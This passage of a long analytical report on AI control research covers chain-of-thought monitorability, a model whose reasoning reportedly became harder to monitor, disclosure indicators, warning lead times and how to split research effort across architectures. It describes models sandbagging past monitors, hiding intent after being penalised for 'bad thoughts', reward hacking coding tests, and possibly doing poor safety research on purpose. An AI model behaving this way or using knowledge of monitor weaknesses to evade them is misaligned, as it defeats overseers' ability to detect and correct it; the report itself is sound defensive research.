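Redwood Research replies to part of this that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could be two or three times deeper than they were. That might help explain the gap between Astra and Sol, but not the gap between Astra and GPT-4. Newer training methods probably get more out of each layer, so someone who watched only depth would have underestimated the change. The user's figure for the gap between Astra and Sol is only about half of UK AISI's. Such results depend on the questions and on how hard the testers try to get the best performance from the model.

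A rise in this ability isn't necessarily a sign of a new design, since a better model will usually do better with and without writing. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) therefore suggests comparing the two. It would express both on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. If $\Delta O$ is the gain in overall capability, $\Delta N$ is the gain without written reasoning, and past models gained $s$ points without writing for each point overall, the excess is

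$$\text{excess} = \Delta N - s\,\Delta O$$

Suppose that in the past, a ten-point overall improvement came with an eight-point improvement without written reasoning, so $s = 0.8$. If a new model gains ten points overall and fifteen without written reasoning, the excess is $15 - 0.8 \times 10 = 7$ points. Something about the model's design or training has moved reasoning out of the text faster than general progress would explain.

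This comparison would help with the dispute over Astra. If greater capability caused the loss of monitorability, as OpenAI says, Astra should be close to the trend. A large excess would point to the architecture or the training method, although it wouldn't show which. Astra would be just as hard to monitor if the excess were zero, so a control team needs to track the ability itself as well as the excess.

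As with the tests Schulz proposes, the ability is hard to measure fairly. The figure will be too low if the model performs below its ability, and it could be too high if too much training on similar questions teaches the model something new. It isn't clear what fair preparation would mean for a very different architecture. Developers could at least get the sign earlier by measuring the excess on small prototypes and estimating what a change would do at full size.

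### Testing whether monitors still work

The signs described so far concern what a system could do unobserved. A developer with a trained model can also test directly whether monitors catch it misbehaving. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) describes a small test of this kind. Agents worked on one of six main tasks while secretly doing one of nine side tasks, and a monitor that knew only about the main task judged whether the agent was doing anything else. METR set each monitor to flag 5% of runs that had no side task.

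When GPT-5 completed a side task, monitors caught it an average of 52% of the time without access to its reasoning and 80% of the time with access. METR's summary gives the improvement as more than 50 percentage points, but the difference between these figures is 28 points. The mistake may come from using the relative increase, which is 54%. Access to reasoning made much less difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Monitors caught that model very often even without access, and when they did have access, it was only to summaries of the reasoning.

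METR also compared the agent's time horizon with the monitor's. When the reasoning was hidden, the ratio between the two helped predict how often an agent got away with its side task. A developer could calculate this ratio for a new agent and its trusted model before running any monitoring tests. If the agent can handle eight-hour tasks and the trusted model one-hour tasks, the ratio is 8. If the next agent can handle sixteen-hour tasks and the trusted model hasn't changed, the ratio is 16. A rising ratio would give some warning that property 5 (a trusted model understands the work it checks) was weakening.

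METR calls this work early-stage. The set of tasks was small, and nobody had trained the agents to hide their side tasks well, so the catch rates could be too high. The monitors could also have been better. The figures are therefore more useful as the first measurement in a series than as evidence that any particular monitor is good enough.

What a test measures also matters. *Monitoring Monitorability* uses three kinds of test, covering planted hints, reasoning steps and misbehaviour, all of which OpenAI also ran on Astra. *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability is still an open ...*, a LessWrong post by researchers who worked with such tests, argues that only the misbehaviour tests show how useful monitoring is for catching misbehaviour. The other two kinds show at best how well a model reports what influenced it and spells out its steps. If a developer published only an average of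 all three, that average could stay steady while the misbehaviour results, which are the ones that matter for control, got worse.

Trends in these signs can also reverse. Before Astra, OpenAI reported that models became less able to control their chains of thought with more reinforcement learning and more time to think. In one small open model, the control score fell by more than a factor of ten over training. In Astra, however, control increased during reinforcement learning. Developers therefore need to measure each new model instead of assuming that earlier trends will continue.

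### Five indicators and an audit

Davies and Bearman propose that developers report five indicators, one for each condition that chain-of-thought monitoring depends on:

- **Access and architecture:** whether qualified outsiders can read the raw chain of thought and check the relevant details of the model's design
- **Naturalness:** how easily a person can follow the reasoning, on a scale from 0 to 4
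- **Faithfulness:** results from several tests of whether the text reflects how the model reached its answer
- **Detection:** the share of harmful acts that a monitoring system misses
- **Uplift:** how much better monitors do with the chain of thought than with actions alone

They chose these from 21 candidates, scoring each from 1 to 5 on five criteria: how informative it was, whether a good method existed, whether outsiders could check the result, how easy it would be for developers to report, and how realistic it was to expect them to. Outside access to the chain of thought scored highest, with 22 out of 25. Details of the architecture scored 17, mainly because companies regard them as sensitive. Training pressure on the chain of thought is the best-documented cause of disguised reasoning, but it scored only 12 because outsiders can't verify it.

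This way of choosing favours signs that people can check over signs that come early. Of the five indicators, only the architectural details could warn of a change before training, because the other four need a finished model. The scores are rough. The first author assigned them and a second author reviewed them, and the paper defines only the lowest and highest marks on each scale.

Davies and Bearman then audited what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. All three had disclosed fully on uplift and partially on everything else. "Partial" could mean that a company had tested only one subject area, published the result in a research paper instead of a system card, or shared only summaries of the reasoning.

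Two of the companies have made conditional promises about architecture. Google DeepMind says it may give outsiders raw chains of thought to help them estimate an upper limit on how much ability a model could be hiding. Anthropic says it would generally try to share information about a model's architecture with outside evaluators if that information was highly relevant to a risk assessment. Each company decides when its condition applies.

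Developers could also game some of the indicators. A company could raise its naturalness score by training the model to write reasoning that looks clear. Redwood Research considered adding a similar requirement to its own definition but decided against it, because training for this directly might make the text less faithful or make a loss of faithfulness harder to notice. Davies and Bearman don't prescribe particular tests, partly to make gaming harder, and they expect that a company that improved one indicator at the expense of another would look inconsistent. But letting companies choose their own tests also makes the companies hard to compare. A small shared set of tests, alongside whatever else each company wanted to report, would probably be worth the extra risk of gaming.

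### What Redwood Research wants companies to disclose

When reports about Astra's design came out, outsiders had a press story and a reply from OpenAI that left the main question open. TNW quotes Pachocki as saying he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". A week later, Redwood Research made three proposals that would replace press reports with regular disclosures.

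Companies could provide early warning by regularly publishing verified information about how much hidden reasoning and communication their architectures allow. They would report opaque serial depth for all general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes used only internally. They would also report whether agents exchange vectors or store shared memories as vectors. An outside verifier could check these reports without seeing the designs, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false claims.

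Second, companies would share their evidence about how monitorable these models are and how this varies with architecture and training. Outside experts would see the full results, run their own experiments and publish their findings, leaving out trade secrets. Redwood suggests doing this about every six months, and possibly whenever a new method greatly increases depth.

The third proposal is for each company to publish a policy explaining which architectures it thinks could reduce monitorability, what evidence would convince it that a particular one doesn't, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. The policy would also include a rough figure for how much the company invests in such designs, for example as a share of its research computing.

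Only the first and third proposals could reveal a change before the new model was nearly ready. The first would be easy to carry out, since a company can state its model's depth as a multiple of an open model's and reveal little else. Pachocki described Astra's depth this way, but he compared it with GPT-4, whose depth is also secret. Outsiders could have estimated Astra's depth from a statement like "twice as deep as Gemma 3 27B". Verification by interview is the weak point, because employees may not know how every prototype works, and some may not want to contradict their employer.

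### How much warning researchers need

The value of a warning depends on how long people need to respond. If adapting a control measure takes $R$ months and the warning comes $L$ months before the new system is in use, the time without an adapted measure is

$$\text{gap} = \max(R - L,\ 0)$$

The public had two days' notice of Astra's reported design. A team outside OpenAI that needed six months to adapt its monitor would have been nearly six months late. OpenAI's staff knew about the design much earlier, so a team inside the company could have had its monitor ready in time.

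Regular disclosure would help, but less than it first seems. Suppose a company finishes a capable prototype nine months before it releases a model with the same design, and publishes its report every six months. If the report comes out just after the prototype is ready, $L$ is nine months and there is no gap. If the prototype is ready just after a report, the next one comes six months later, so $L$ is three months and the gap is three months. Publishing an extra report as soon as depth jumps would avoid that delay.

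The risk during the gap depends on the fallback. If the company in the earlier example started using an agent that reasons in vectors before it had a new monitor, it would have only the 60% catch rate it gets from monitoring actions alone. It could instead keep using the old agent until the new monitor was ready, or give the new agent only jobs where narrow permissions limit the damage.

Researchers can also close the gap by reducing $R$, which doesn't depend on anyone else's honesty. If a team has already recorded what its monitor relies on and tested the monitor on a small looped model, it might need two months to adapt instead of six. This preparation helps even when no warning comes, which is a good reason not to put all the effort into better warning signs.

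Some warnings will be wrong, so the first response should be cheap. If preparing costs $c$ and being unprepared costs $h$, it is worth preparing when the probability $p$ that the warning is right satisfies

$$p > \frac{c}{h}$$

If a month of work would prevent a loss equivalent to ten months of work, a team should respond even if only one warning in eight is right. Rebuilding a whole monitoring system would require stronger evidence. The responses suggested in the table take more work as the evidence gets closer to an actual failure.

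| Sign | When it is available | Who can check it | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque serial depth grows much faster than 1.22 times a year | Before training | The developer and any verifier it admits | Measure what the monitor catches from actions alone |
| Capability without written reasoning rises faster than the trend | When a prototype is ready | Evaluators who can prevent the model from reasoning in text | Repeat the control tests on the prototype |
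| The agent's time horizon grows much faster than the trusted model's | After training | Anyone who can run both models | Look for a stronger trusted model, or have people check more of the work |
| The monitor misses more harmful acts | After training | Evaluators with access to the raw reasoning | Restrict the agent's permissions, or delay its release |

A developer is more likely to respond if it commits to a response before it has a finished model to sell. Davies and Bearman describe a proposal by Shah and Dragan, published by the DeepMind Institute in September 2026, to require developers to show that any move away from written reasoning doesn't reduce monitorability. Under that rule, a missing or unclear result would count against the new design. At present, the burden is mostly on critics to show that a design is harmful.

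Pachocki has pledged that OpenAI will hold back from further scaling if monitorability falls too far. This commitment is important because, according to *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI relies mainly on chain-of-thought monitoring. But the pledge doesn't specify how far monitorability would have to fall, which test would show that it had, or who would decide. It also leaves open whether OpenAI could keep using a model internally after it stopped scaling, and what would allow scaling to resume.

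OpenAI released Astra despite the sharp fall in how much sandbagging its monitor caught, and outsiders can't tell from the pledge whether another fall of that size would trigger a pause on the next model. A pause would give control researchers extra time to adapt, but they can't plan around it without knowing the threshold for it.

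## What different research portfolios bet on

Control researchers have to divide their effort before they know whether any of these warning signs will appear. The right split between current language-model agents and the systems that might replace them depends on three things researchers disagree about: how likely a change in architecture is, how much of today's work would still apply after it, and whether people could redo the rest in time.

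### A simple model of the choice

Let $p$ be the chance that the systems that matter for control resemble current agents. Specialised work is worth 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. Portable work is worth $s$ in either case. In the earlier example, the action-only monitor catches 60% of harmful acts and the full monitor 90%, so $s$ for the action-only monitor would be about two thirds.

Suppose that each hour of work adds as much as the one before. A team that spends a share $x$ of its time on specialised work and the rest on portable work can expect a value of

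$$px + s(1-x)$$

An hour of specialised work is worth $p$ and an hour of portable work is worth $s$, so the team should do only portable work if $s$ is greater than $p$, and only specialised work if it is smaller. At $p = 0.8$, the action-only monitor isn't worth building on its own. Preparing only for a different kind of system would be worth $1-p$, which is less than specialised work on current agents whenever $p$ is above one half.

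Research usually has diminishing returns, though, because the first month on a problem tends to produce more than the fiftieth. It then makes sense to split the effort. Suppose current agents and their possible successors need entirely separate work, and it is equally important to get both right. If $u(x)$ is the value of spending a share $x$ of the effort on one of them, the expected value is

$$p\,u(x) + (1-p)\,u(1-x)$$

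At the best split, it makes no difference where the team spends a little more time. Writing $u'$ for the value of that extra time, this means

$$p\,u'(x) = (1-p)\,u'(1-x)$$

With logarithmic returns, every doubling of effort adds the same amount, and $u'(x) = 1/x$. The equation becomes

$$\frac{p}{x} = \frac{1-p}{1-x}, \qquad \text{so } x = p$$

The team should spend 80% of its effort on current agents if $p = 0.8$. With square-root returns, four times the effort produces twice the value, and $u'(x) = 1/(2\sqrt{x})$. Then

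$$\frac{x}{1-x} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2 = 4^2 = 16, \qquad \text{so } x = \frac{16}{17} \approx 94\%$$

The table shows the best share for current agents under other assumptions. The last two columns cover the case where failure would be twice as harmful with a new kind of system.

| Chance that current agents persist | Logarithmic returns | Square-root returns | Logarithmic, double stakes after a change | Square-root, double stakes after a change |
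|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 43% | 36% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 67% | 80% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | 82% | 95% |

Even a small hedge can be worth a lot. With square-root returns and $p = 0.8$, the team spends 6% of its effort on new systems. If a change comes, that 6% delivers $\sqrt{1/17}$, or 24%, of the value that full effort would have produced. If no change comes, the team loses only 3% of the value it would have gotten from putting all its effort into current systems. With logarithmic returns, the best hedge is bigger because having done no work at all is infinitely bad. That assumption is too pessimistic if people can start work after the change.

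The model makes several simplifying assumptions. It treats $p$ as something to forecast, although developers partly determine it when they choose a design. It allows only two outcomes, whereas GPT-6 Astra weakened some results and did not affect others. It also assumes that researchers learn nothing about one kind of system by working on the other, and that any researcher could work on either kind.

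The shares also apply to the whole field, not to each team. If 99% of researchers already worked on current agents and the best share were 94%, a new team should work on new systems, even if it thought a change was unlikely.

Nor does the model include time. Suppose that after a change, researchers could redo the specialised work soon enough to recover a share $r$ of its value. With constant returns, specialised work would then be worth $p + (1-p)r$, and portable work would be the better choice only if

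$$s > p + (1-p)r$$

With $p = 0.8$ and $r = 0.5$, the threshold rises from 0.8 to 0.9. Someone who expects to be able to catch up later should therefore hedge less now.

### How likely a change is

Jon Gauthier argued in 2018 that bets on present-day safety work should depend on how confident people are in the current technology. He compared AI with transport in the 1890s, when New York had more than 100,000 horses and their waste threatened public health. A sensible city planner would have looked for better ways to remove the waste. Then cars replaced horses, which made that problem irrelevant and created new ones, such as exhaust fumes, that nobody in the 1890s could have prepared for.

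A change of technology can also leave a problem in place but make the old solutions useless. Horses and cars both run people over, but controlling a runaway horse has little to do with preventing car accidents. Gauthier concluded that if an assumption might fail, researchers should look for solutions that work whether or not it holds.

A change in AI architecture is more likely to make control research's solutions obsolete than to remove the problem they address. Horse manure stopped being a problem for cities when cars replaced horses, but any sufficiently capable AI system might try to cause harm, whatever its architecture. Even if a monitor built for language models didn't work on a world model, someone would still need to limit what the world model could do.

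Gauthier listed assumptions that he thought would mostly be obsolete within decades, including training a system first and deploying it afterwards, learning by small adjustments that reduce error, and building agents around separate tasks. Eight years later, developers still rely on the first two, but the third has weakened because one language model now does many kinds of work. Those decades are far from over, but so far the assumptions have not failed together, which is a reason to estimate $p$ separately for each property that a result needs.

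Google DeepMind argues for a high $p$ in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. More computing power, more data and better algorithms have driven progress so far, and DeepMind argues that these trends can plausibly continue until 2030 and keep producing better systems. It also argues that a rival approach would start far behind in expertise and investment, and would have trouble attracting money while the current one still worked. In 2025, DeepMind saw little evidence of a mature alternative with similar promise. The point about money looks weaker now that researchers are betting billions on alternatives. The rest of the argument has held up well, but it doesn't establish the narrower assumption that control research relies on.

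Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that learns like a human brain, thinks a different kind of AI will need different safety work. His example is MuZero, a 2019 DeepMind system that taught itself board and video games by trial and error. MuZero and language models both use machine learning, but Byrnes considers them wildly different from an alignment perspective. Someone who put $p$ at 0.3 would value work aimed only at the new kind of system at 0.7, and would prefer portable work only if $s$ was above 0.7.

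The few people who prepared for brain-like AI will have done some of the most useful work in the field if Byrnes is right, but much of that work will have no immediate use if language models remain the systems that matter. The bet can still make sense for a small group at a fairly high $p$, because so few others are making it.

### How much of today's work would carry over

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research disagrees with Byrnes mainly about $s$. He expects most of the techniques he thinks about, including learning from human preferences, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a network) and control, to transfer between language models and systems like MuZero. He also expects the change to be gradual. Developers would probably use language models as components of the new systems, and weak versions would appear before strong ones. He points out that the move from game-playing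 systems to language models caused no large break in benchmark trends.

On this view, ordinary control research carries over to new architectures, so a team that works only on current agents is also preparing for their successors. The team loses nothing by not preparing separately for a new architecture if none arrives, but if one does and Greenblatt is wrong about transfer, the team has to start again in whatever time the gradual change allows.

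Part of the dispute is over what "continuous" means. Greenblatt accepts that capabilities can improve gradually through a transition while the systems before and after it differ in ways that matter for alignment. Gradual progress gives researchers time to repeat their tests, but the old results may no longer hold. For example, the chain-of-thought monitor that caught GPT-5.6 Sol's hidden sandbagging mostly failed on Astra.

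#### Learning from human preferences

Safety research has already been through one change of the kind Greenblatt describes. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short clips of an agent playing a video game or moving a simulated robot, and asked which was better. They trained a network to give each clip a score $R$ that predicted these choices:

$$\Pr(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

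They then trained the agent to earn high scores. It could learn some new behaviours, such as a backflip, from about an hour of a person's time.

In 2019, OpenAI applied essentially the same formula to GPT-2, an early language model. The central idea and the mathematics carried over, but a lot of the work around them didn't:

- The researchers had to start from a model that had already learned to write, and add a penalty for drifting too far from it. Otherwise the model could have found strange text that earned high scores.
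- They had to collect new judgements, because choices between clips of a robot say nothing about prose. They used about 5,000 comparisons to teach a writing style and 60,000 to teach summarising.
- They had to find new evidence that the method worked. A video game keeps its own score, which researchers can compare with the learned one, but a summary has no such score. The summarising models copied whole sentences from the source, and the people judging them liked the results, perhaps because they were relying on simple rules of thumb.

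#### Interpretability

In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI described parts of a network that recognises objects in photographs. Some of its units responded to curves, and others detected cars from the combination of windows and wheels. To find out what a unit responded to, the researchers could gradually adjust the pixels of an image to make the unit as active as possible.

Words can't change gradually in this way, so that tool was much less useful for language models. Transformers also contain attention layers, which move information between words and have no counterpart in the older image network. Researchers at Anthropic developed new mathematics for these layers in 2021, starting with Transformers of at most two layers. Individual units in language models often responded to many unrelated things, which led researchers to the sparse decomposition described earlier. Researchers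 still aimed to trace how a network combines simple features into more complex ones, and they kept habits such as collecting the examples that activate a component most strongly.

#### What the two cases imply about $s$

In both cases the method survived but the measurements did not. An estimate of $s$ therefore depends on what is counted: it would be close to 1 for methods and close to 0 for trained networks, data and test results. Control research produces both kinds of output. Having a red team attack the safety measures should carry over to almost any agent, while a 90% catch rate applies only to the monitor and agent tested.

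The history probably makes transfer look easier than it is, because these are two of the best-known successes and people tend to forget the methods that fell out of use. In 2017, DeepMind researchers proposed small grid-like game worlds as minimal safety checks, but evaluators rarely use them to test today's agents. One of them tested whether an agent behaved differently when its supervisor was absent. That is still a central problem, but evaluators now study it with simulated offices and code repositories.

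Both changes also moved AI towards language. Once models could read instructions and explain themselves, many safety experiments became easier to run. A change from language models to systems that plan in abstract states would move AI away from language, so less of the existing research could remain useful.

The first transfer took about two years for learning from preferences and about one for interpretability. Nobody needed either method urgently at the time. If a new architecture were dangerous soon after it appeared, a method that took two years to adapt would do little good despite its high $s$.

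### Whether the work can wait

Google DeepMind deliberately leaves some risks for later. It assumes that capability won't jump suddenly if computing power and research effort grow gradually, so researchers should see a new risk coming and will know more about it when they start work. They may still have little time, because AI could speed up AI research, so DeepMind plans to use AI to speed up safety research too. It expects both kinds of research to accelerate at similar rates for now, because AI should help with tasks they share, such as running experiments and preparing data. It doesn't know which would benefit more in the longer term.

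If AI can redo the work, $r$ is high and there is less reason to hedge now, but only if people can trust the result. DeepMind points out that an aligned model would try its best to align its successor, while control measures only aim to stop a misaligned model from causing severe harm. A misaligned model could deliberately do poor safety research, and people might not notice because novel research is hard to check. A team that relies only on control therefore can't assume that current models will adapt its work to future ones.

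In a related debate, a defender of current methods argued that instead of checking every piece of AI-written safety research, people could test an AI system's judgement in other ways and then hand the work over. He thought careful use of current methods might reduce the risk from handing over to superintelligence to perhaps 25%. He also said that in many fields, such as medicine and computer chess, most progress comes from small improvements that combine well, and large changes that wipe out earlier work are uncommon.

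A critic replied that AI architecture would almost certainly change at some point before superintelligence. The defender might care mainly about whether the change came before or after AI took over most of the research, but the critic argued that the timing shouldn't settle the question. Either way, people would need to recognise whether the AI's safety work would hold for a new kind of system, because work that looked good but failed after the change could be fatal.

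The critic has the stronger argument about how much people need to understand, but that doesn't mean everyone should work on future architectures. Someone who could state what a safety result depends on, and had seen some results fail on an unusual model, would be much better able to judge research done by an AI. A few such people might be enough. Control research on current agents could also make it safer to use those agents for this research, which is Redwood Research's aim.

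AI help would also speed up the people designing new architectures. If it cut both the warning time and the time needed to adapt a monitor from months to weeks, researchers would be no better prepared when a new system arrived.

### What researchers work on now

*Whose Safety?* (2026) tracks the topics of AI safety papers. Robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling together rose from 18% of papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025, as safety researchers followed the industry towards large language models. Work on understanding models, including interpretability, fell from 55.9% to 32.5%. Agent foundations, the most theoretical group, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%.

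The 2020 figures are rough, since the percentages could come from as few as 34 papers. The counts also don't show how much money or staff time went into each topic, or how many papers depend on a particular architecture. Still, one paper in 170 is about agent foundations, so the field isn't putting much into the kind of theory that depends least on current systems.

The table compares what different portfolios would be worth with and without a change of architecture.

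| Portfolio | If the architecture stays the same | If it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Broad methods for the current paradigm | Developers can use them at short notice | Many survive a change within the paradigm, but a new paradigm would require new plans |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Monitors see more than actions alone reveal, for as long as models write informative reasoning | A move to latent reasoning removes most of the benefit |
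| Preparation for continual learning | Most of it has little immediate use | It is very useful if continual learning is the change that comes, and much less so otherwise |
| Steering the architecture | It brings little benefit unless developers adopt a new design | It could make the new system easier to oversee, if developers choose the design |
| Theory independent of architecture | It may produce little that developers can use in time | Results hold if the new system meets their assumptions |
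| Effort spread over many topics | No single topic gets as much attention as a focused programme would give it | Some of the work survives almost any change |

### Portfolios that bet on current systems

Google DeepMind wants an "anytime" approach, one that developers could put into practice quickly if powerful AI arrived sooner than expected. It considers powerful AI plausible by 2030, so it concentrates on measures that fit the way developers already train and run models. It counts tools and scaffolds as part of the current paradigm and wants its approach to keep working when they change. A new memory feature should therefore be less of a problem for DeepMind than for a team that has tested only one scaffold.

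But DeepMind postpones some work for reasons that depend on the architecture. It doesn't directly address the risk that a model's goals might drift as it learns during a task, partly because current designs are less able to reason in long sequences, a tradeoff developers made to train them efficiently. If a new design overcame that limit, this reason for waiting would no longer hold, and some of DeepMind's methods would stop working.

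OpenAI has made a narrower bet. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki calls chain-of-thought monitoring OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether its alignment methods work. OpenAI rewards a model for the outcome of its reasoning but tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so even extensive training gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. Written reasoning also accounts for much of what these models can do, so a monitor can watch the part of the system that is improving fastest.

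Experiments gave the bet some support. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that monitors could catch models exploiting loopholes, such as by getting round the tests in a coding task. When OpenAI penalised the models for "bad thoughts", most of the misbehaviour continued and the models hid their intent. OpenAI suggested at the time that this kind of monitoring might be one of the few tools for overseeing superhuman models.

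OpenAI has also made a sacrifice to protect its bet. According to Pachocki, it hid the chain of thought from users of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, mainly so that nobody would feel pressure to make it presentable. In assumption-based planning, this is a shaping action. It dealt with training pressure but couldn't prevent the other causes of decline that Pachocki now lists, which include models getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and needing less of it.

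In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, OpenAI's Tomek Korbak (2025) said the most worrying threat to chain-of-thought monitoring was probably a move from Transformers to architectures that do more sophisticated reasoning in latent space, where monitors could no longer read it. He recommended measuring monitorability and using the results in training and deployment decisions, and saw no significant drawbacks to doing so.

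OpenAI has some control over $p$, because it can refuse to build a model that reasons in vectors, but it has less control over what its competitors build. The decline in Astra's monitorability shows that the bet can start to fail even without such a model. OpenAI warns in Astra's system card that if monitorability declines by similar amounts in the next generations, the company would probably soon have much less confidence in its ability to detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

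OpenAI's main technical hedge is to combine chain-of-thought monitoring with monitors that read the network's internal states. That would help if models kept the same design but wrote out less of their reasoning. It might also help with latent reasoning, as it did in the small models that Ferreira and colleagues tested, although OpenAI would have to rebuild the monitors for the new network. Pachocki also wants to build an automated AI researcher and work on alignment with it, so OpenAI is also betting on a high $r$. If monitoring got worse before that researcher was trustworthy, OpenAI would have trouble checking its work, so the same problem could make both bets fail.

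### Preparing for one change

Researchers who prepare for continual learning accept that they may be too early, because current models mostly can't do it yet. Some study how an agent's goals might change as it learns. For example, they could train a model on two goals that apply in different situations, then put it in a situation where both apply and see which one it keeps. Others want evaluators to track how a system's behaviour develops over time instead of testing a single version.

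A third group tries to make the safer kind of continual learning work well enough that developers choose it. In 2026, Biddulph and Carroll proposed that a model could learn from its successes and failures by having another model rewrite its instructions. People can read these instructions, and the model's weights stay the same. The method doesn't yet perform as well as changing the weights. Its supporters hope to use it for the lessons that matter most for safety and leave the rest to ordinary training.

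The order in which methods arrive could matter. If text memory becomes common first, companies will build scaffolds around it and use the notes to find errors. A method that stores lessons in weights would then have to be much better to be worth switching to. But improving text memory also makes agents more capable. Similarly, learning from human preferences and OpenAI's first reasoning models brought safety benefits but probably also sped up progress towards dangerous capabilities.

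The allocation model gives another reason for caution about preparing for a single change. Suppose the 20% chance of a new architecture consists of four equally likely changes, each needing its own work. With square-root returns, the best share for each case is proportional to the square of its probability, so each change should get

$$\frac{0.05^2}{0.8^2 + 4 \times 0.05^2} \approx 0.4\%$$

of the effort. The four together get about 1.5%, compared with 6% when one body of work would do for all of them. With logarithmic returns, each gets 5% and the total stays at 20%. Work that helps with several possible changes is therefore easier to justify than work on any one of them, unless that one is much more likely than the rest. Continual learning may be, because companies have a strong commercial reason to build it.

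### Steering the architecture

Some researchers would rather influence the next architecture than predict it. In *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world*, Watts and Sokol (2026) propose training separate parts of a network for strategic planning and for different kinds of dangerous ability, such as hacking or virology. A monitor would then track which parts the model was using. If the model used only the virology part, it might be helping a student with homework, but if it also used the parts for deception and long-term planning, that would be a reason to look more closely.

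This approach is appealing because it would work even if the model wrote nothing down. Reading the signal would also add little to the cost of running the model, whereas using a second model to read the chain of thought can add as much as 20%. Many developers already use networks in which only some parts are active for each token, so the basic structure isn't unusual. Watts and Sokol also argue that this approach has received far less investment than chain-of-thought monitoring or interpretability, so moderate spending on it could have a large effect.

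So far it is a proposal with a list of experiments. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that an ability might leak into parts of the network where it doesn't belong, that separation could make the model less capable, and that nobody has tested such methods much at the scale of leading models. Developers may also need to include the separation from the start of training, in which case a company couldn't easily add it to a finished model after discovering that its monitor no longer worked.

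In the allocation model, this work raises the value of the changed case without estimating its probability. If developers adopt a monitorable design, researchers gain a new source of evidence just as the chain of thought becomes less useful. If developers keep their present designs, the proposal does nothing for the models in use. If they switch to some other design for commercial reasons, the proposal's details may not apply. Its success depends more on what a few companies choose than on the quality of the research.

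### Theory that doesn't depend on architecture

Some theorists try to avoid the problem by proving things about intelligent agents in general. For example, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has studied when an agent that can rewrite itself would keep its values. Such proofs don't refer to layers or tokens, so replacing Transformers with another network wouldn't affect them. Gauthier doubted that much practical safety work would survive a change in architecture, but agreed that the most philosophical work would.

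But $s$ measures how valuable the work is, not only whether it survives, so a theorem that remains true forever has a low $s$ if nobody can use it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* grants that some approaches could offer more general guarantees, but doubts they will be ready in time. Someone also has to show that a real system meets the theorem's assumptions, and a network trained on human text may not have clearly defined values for the theorem to describe.

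Pachocki is similarly doubtful about one of the most useful things theory could provide, an account of how a model's training determines its behaviour in new situations. He says no satisfactory theory exists and that people are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI, which is partly why he emphasises monitoring so much. If architecture changes next year, theoretical results would be among the few that still applied, but they probably wouldn't be practical yet. Theorists will have had more time if architecture stays the same for ten years, though their results won't need to be as general.

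Theory can also make narrower claims. The theorem by He and colleagues covers every Transformer with a fixed depth, and it already helps researchers decide when they can rely on written reasoning. It won't hold after every architecture change, but its assumptions show which changes it will hold after. For control research, this kind of result looks like a better use of a small theory budget than a fully general account of agents.

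### Spreading effort

More than 100 contributors from 13 countries produced the 2026 Singapore Consensus after a meeting in May. It recommends work in four areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, controlling them after release, and preparing society for failures. Preparing society became a separate area this year because misuse and malfunctions had increased despite efforts to prevent them.

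Work on preparing society is the least sensitive to architecture. If hospitals fix flaws in their software sooner, they are safer from an attack by a language model, a world model or a person. Screening orders for synthetic DNA also helps against all three. These measures would keep much of their value no matter how soon AI architecture changed, and they are useful even if it never changes.

Other priorities in the document, including honest and readable chains of thought, depend heavily on current systems. The document doesn't specify how much effort each priority should get, so it can't be used to decide how large a hedge should be. A list that more than 100 people can agree on will also tend to include most of what any large group of them considers important.

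A variety of topics can also make a portfolio look more diversified than it is. A funder might pay for one project on chain-of-thought monitoring, one on prompt injection and one on sandbagging, and all three might use the same few language models. If those models stopped being representative, all three sets of results would become doubtful at once. The funder could reduce that risk by asking one project to repeat its main test on a looped or diffusion model, which would cost far less than adding a fourth topic.

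The Consensus also says that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. If so, some of the money for any of these portfolios would do more good helping developers adopt measures that already work. Permissions and complete logs would be sensible places to start, because they protect current systems and should remain useful after most architecture changes.
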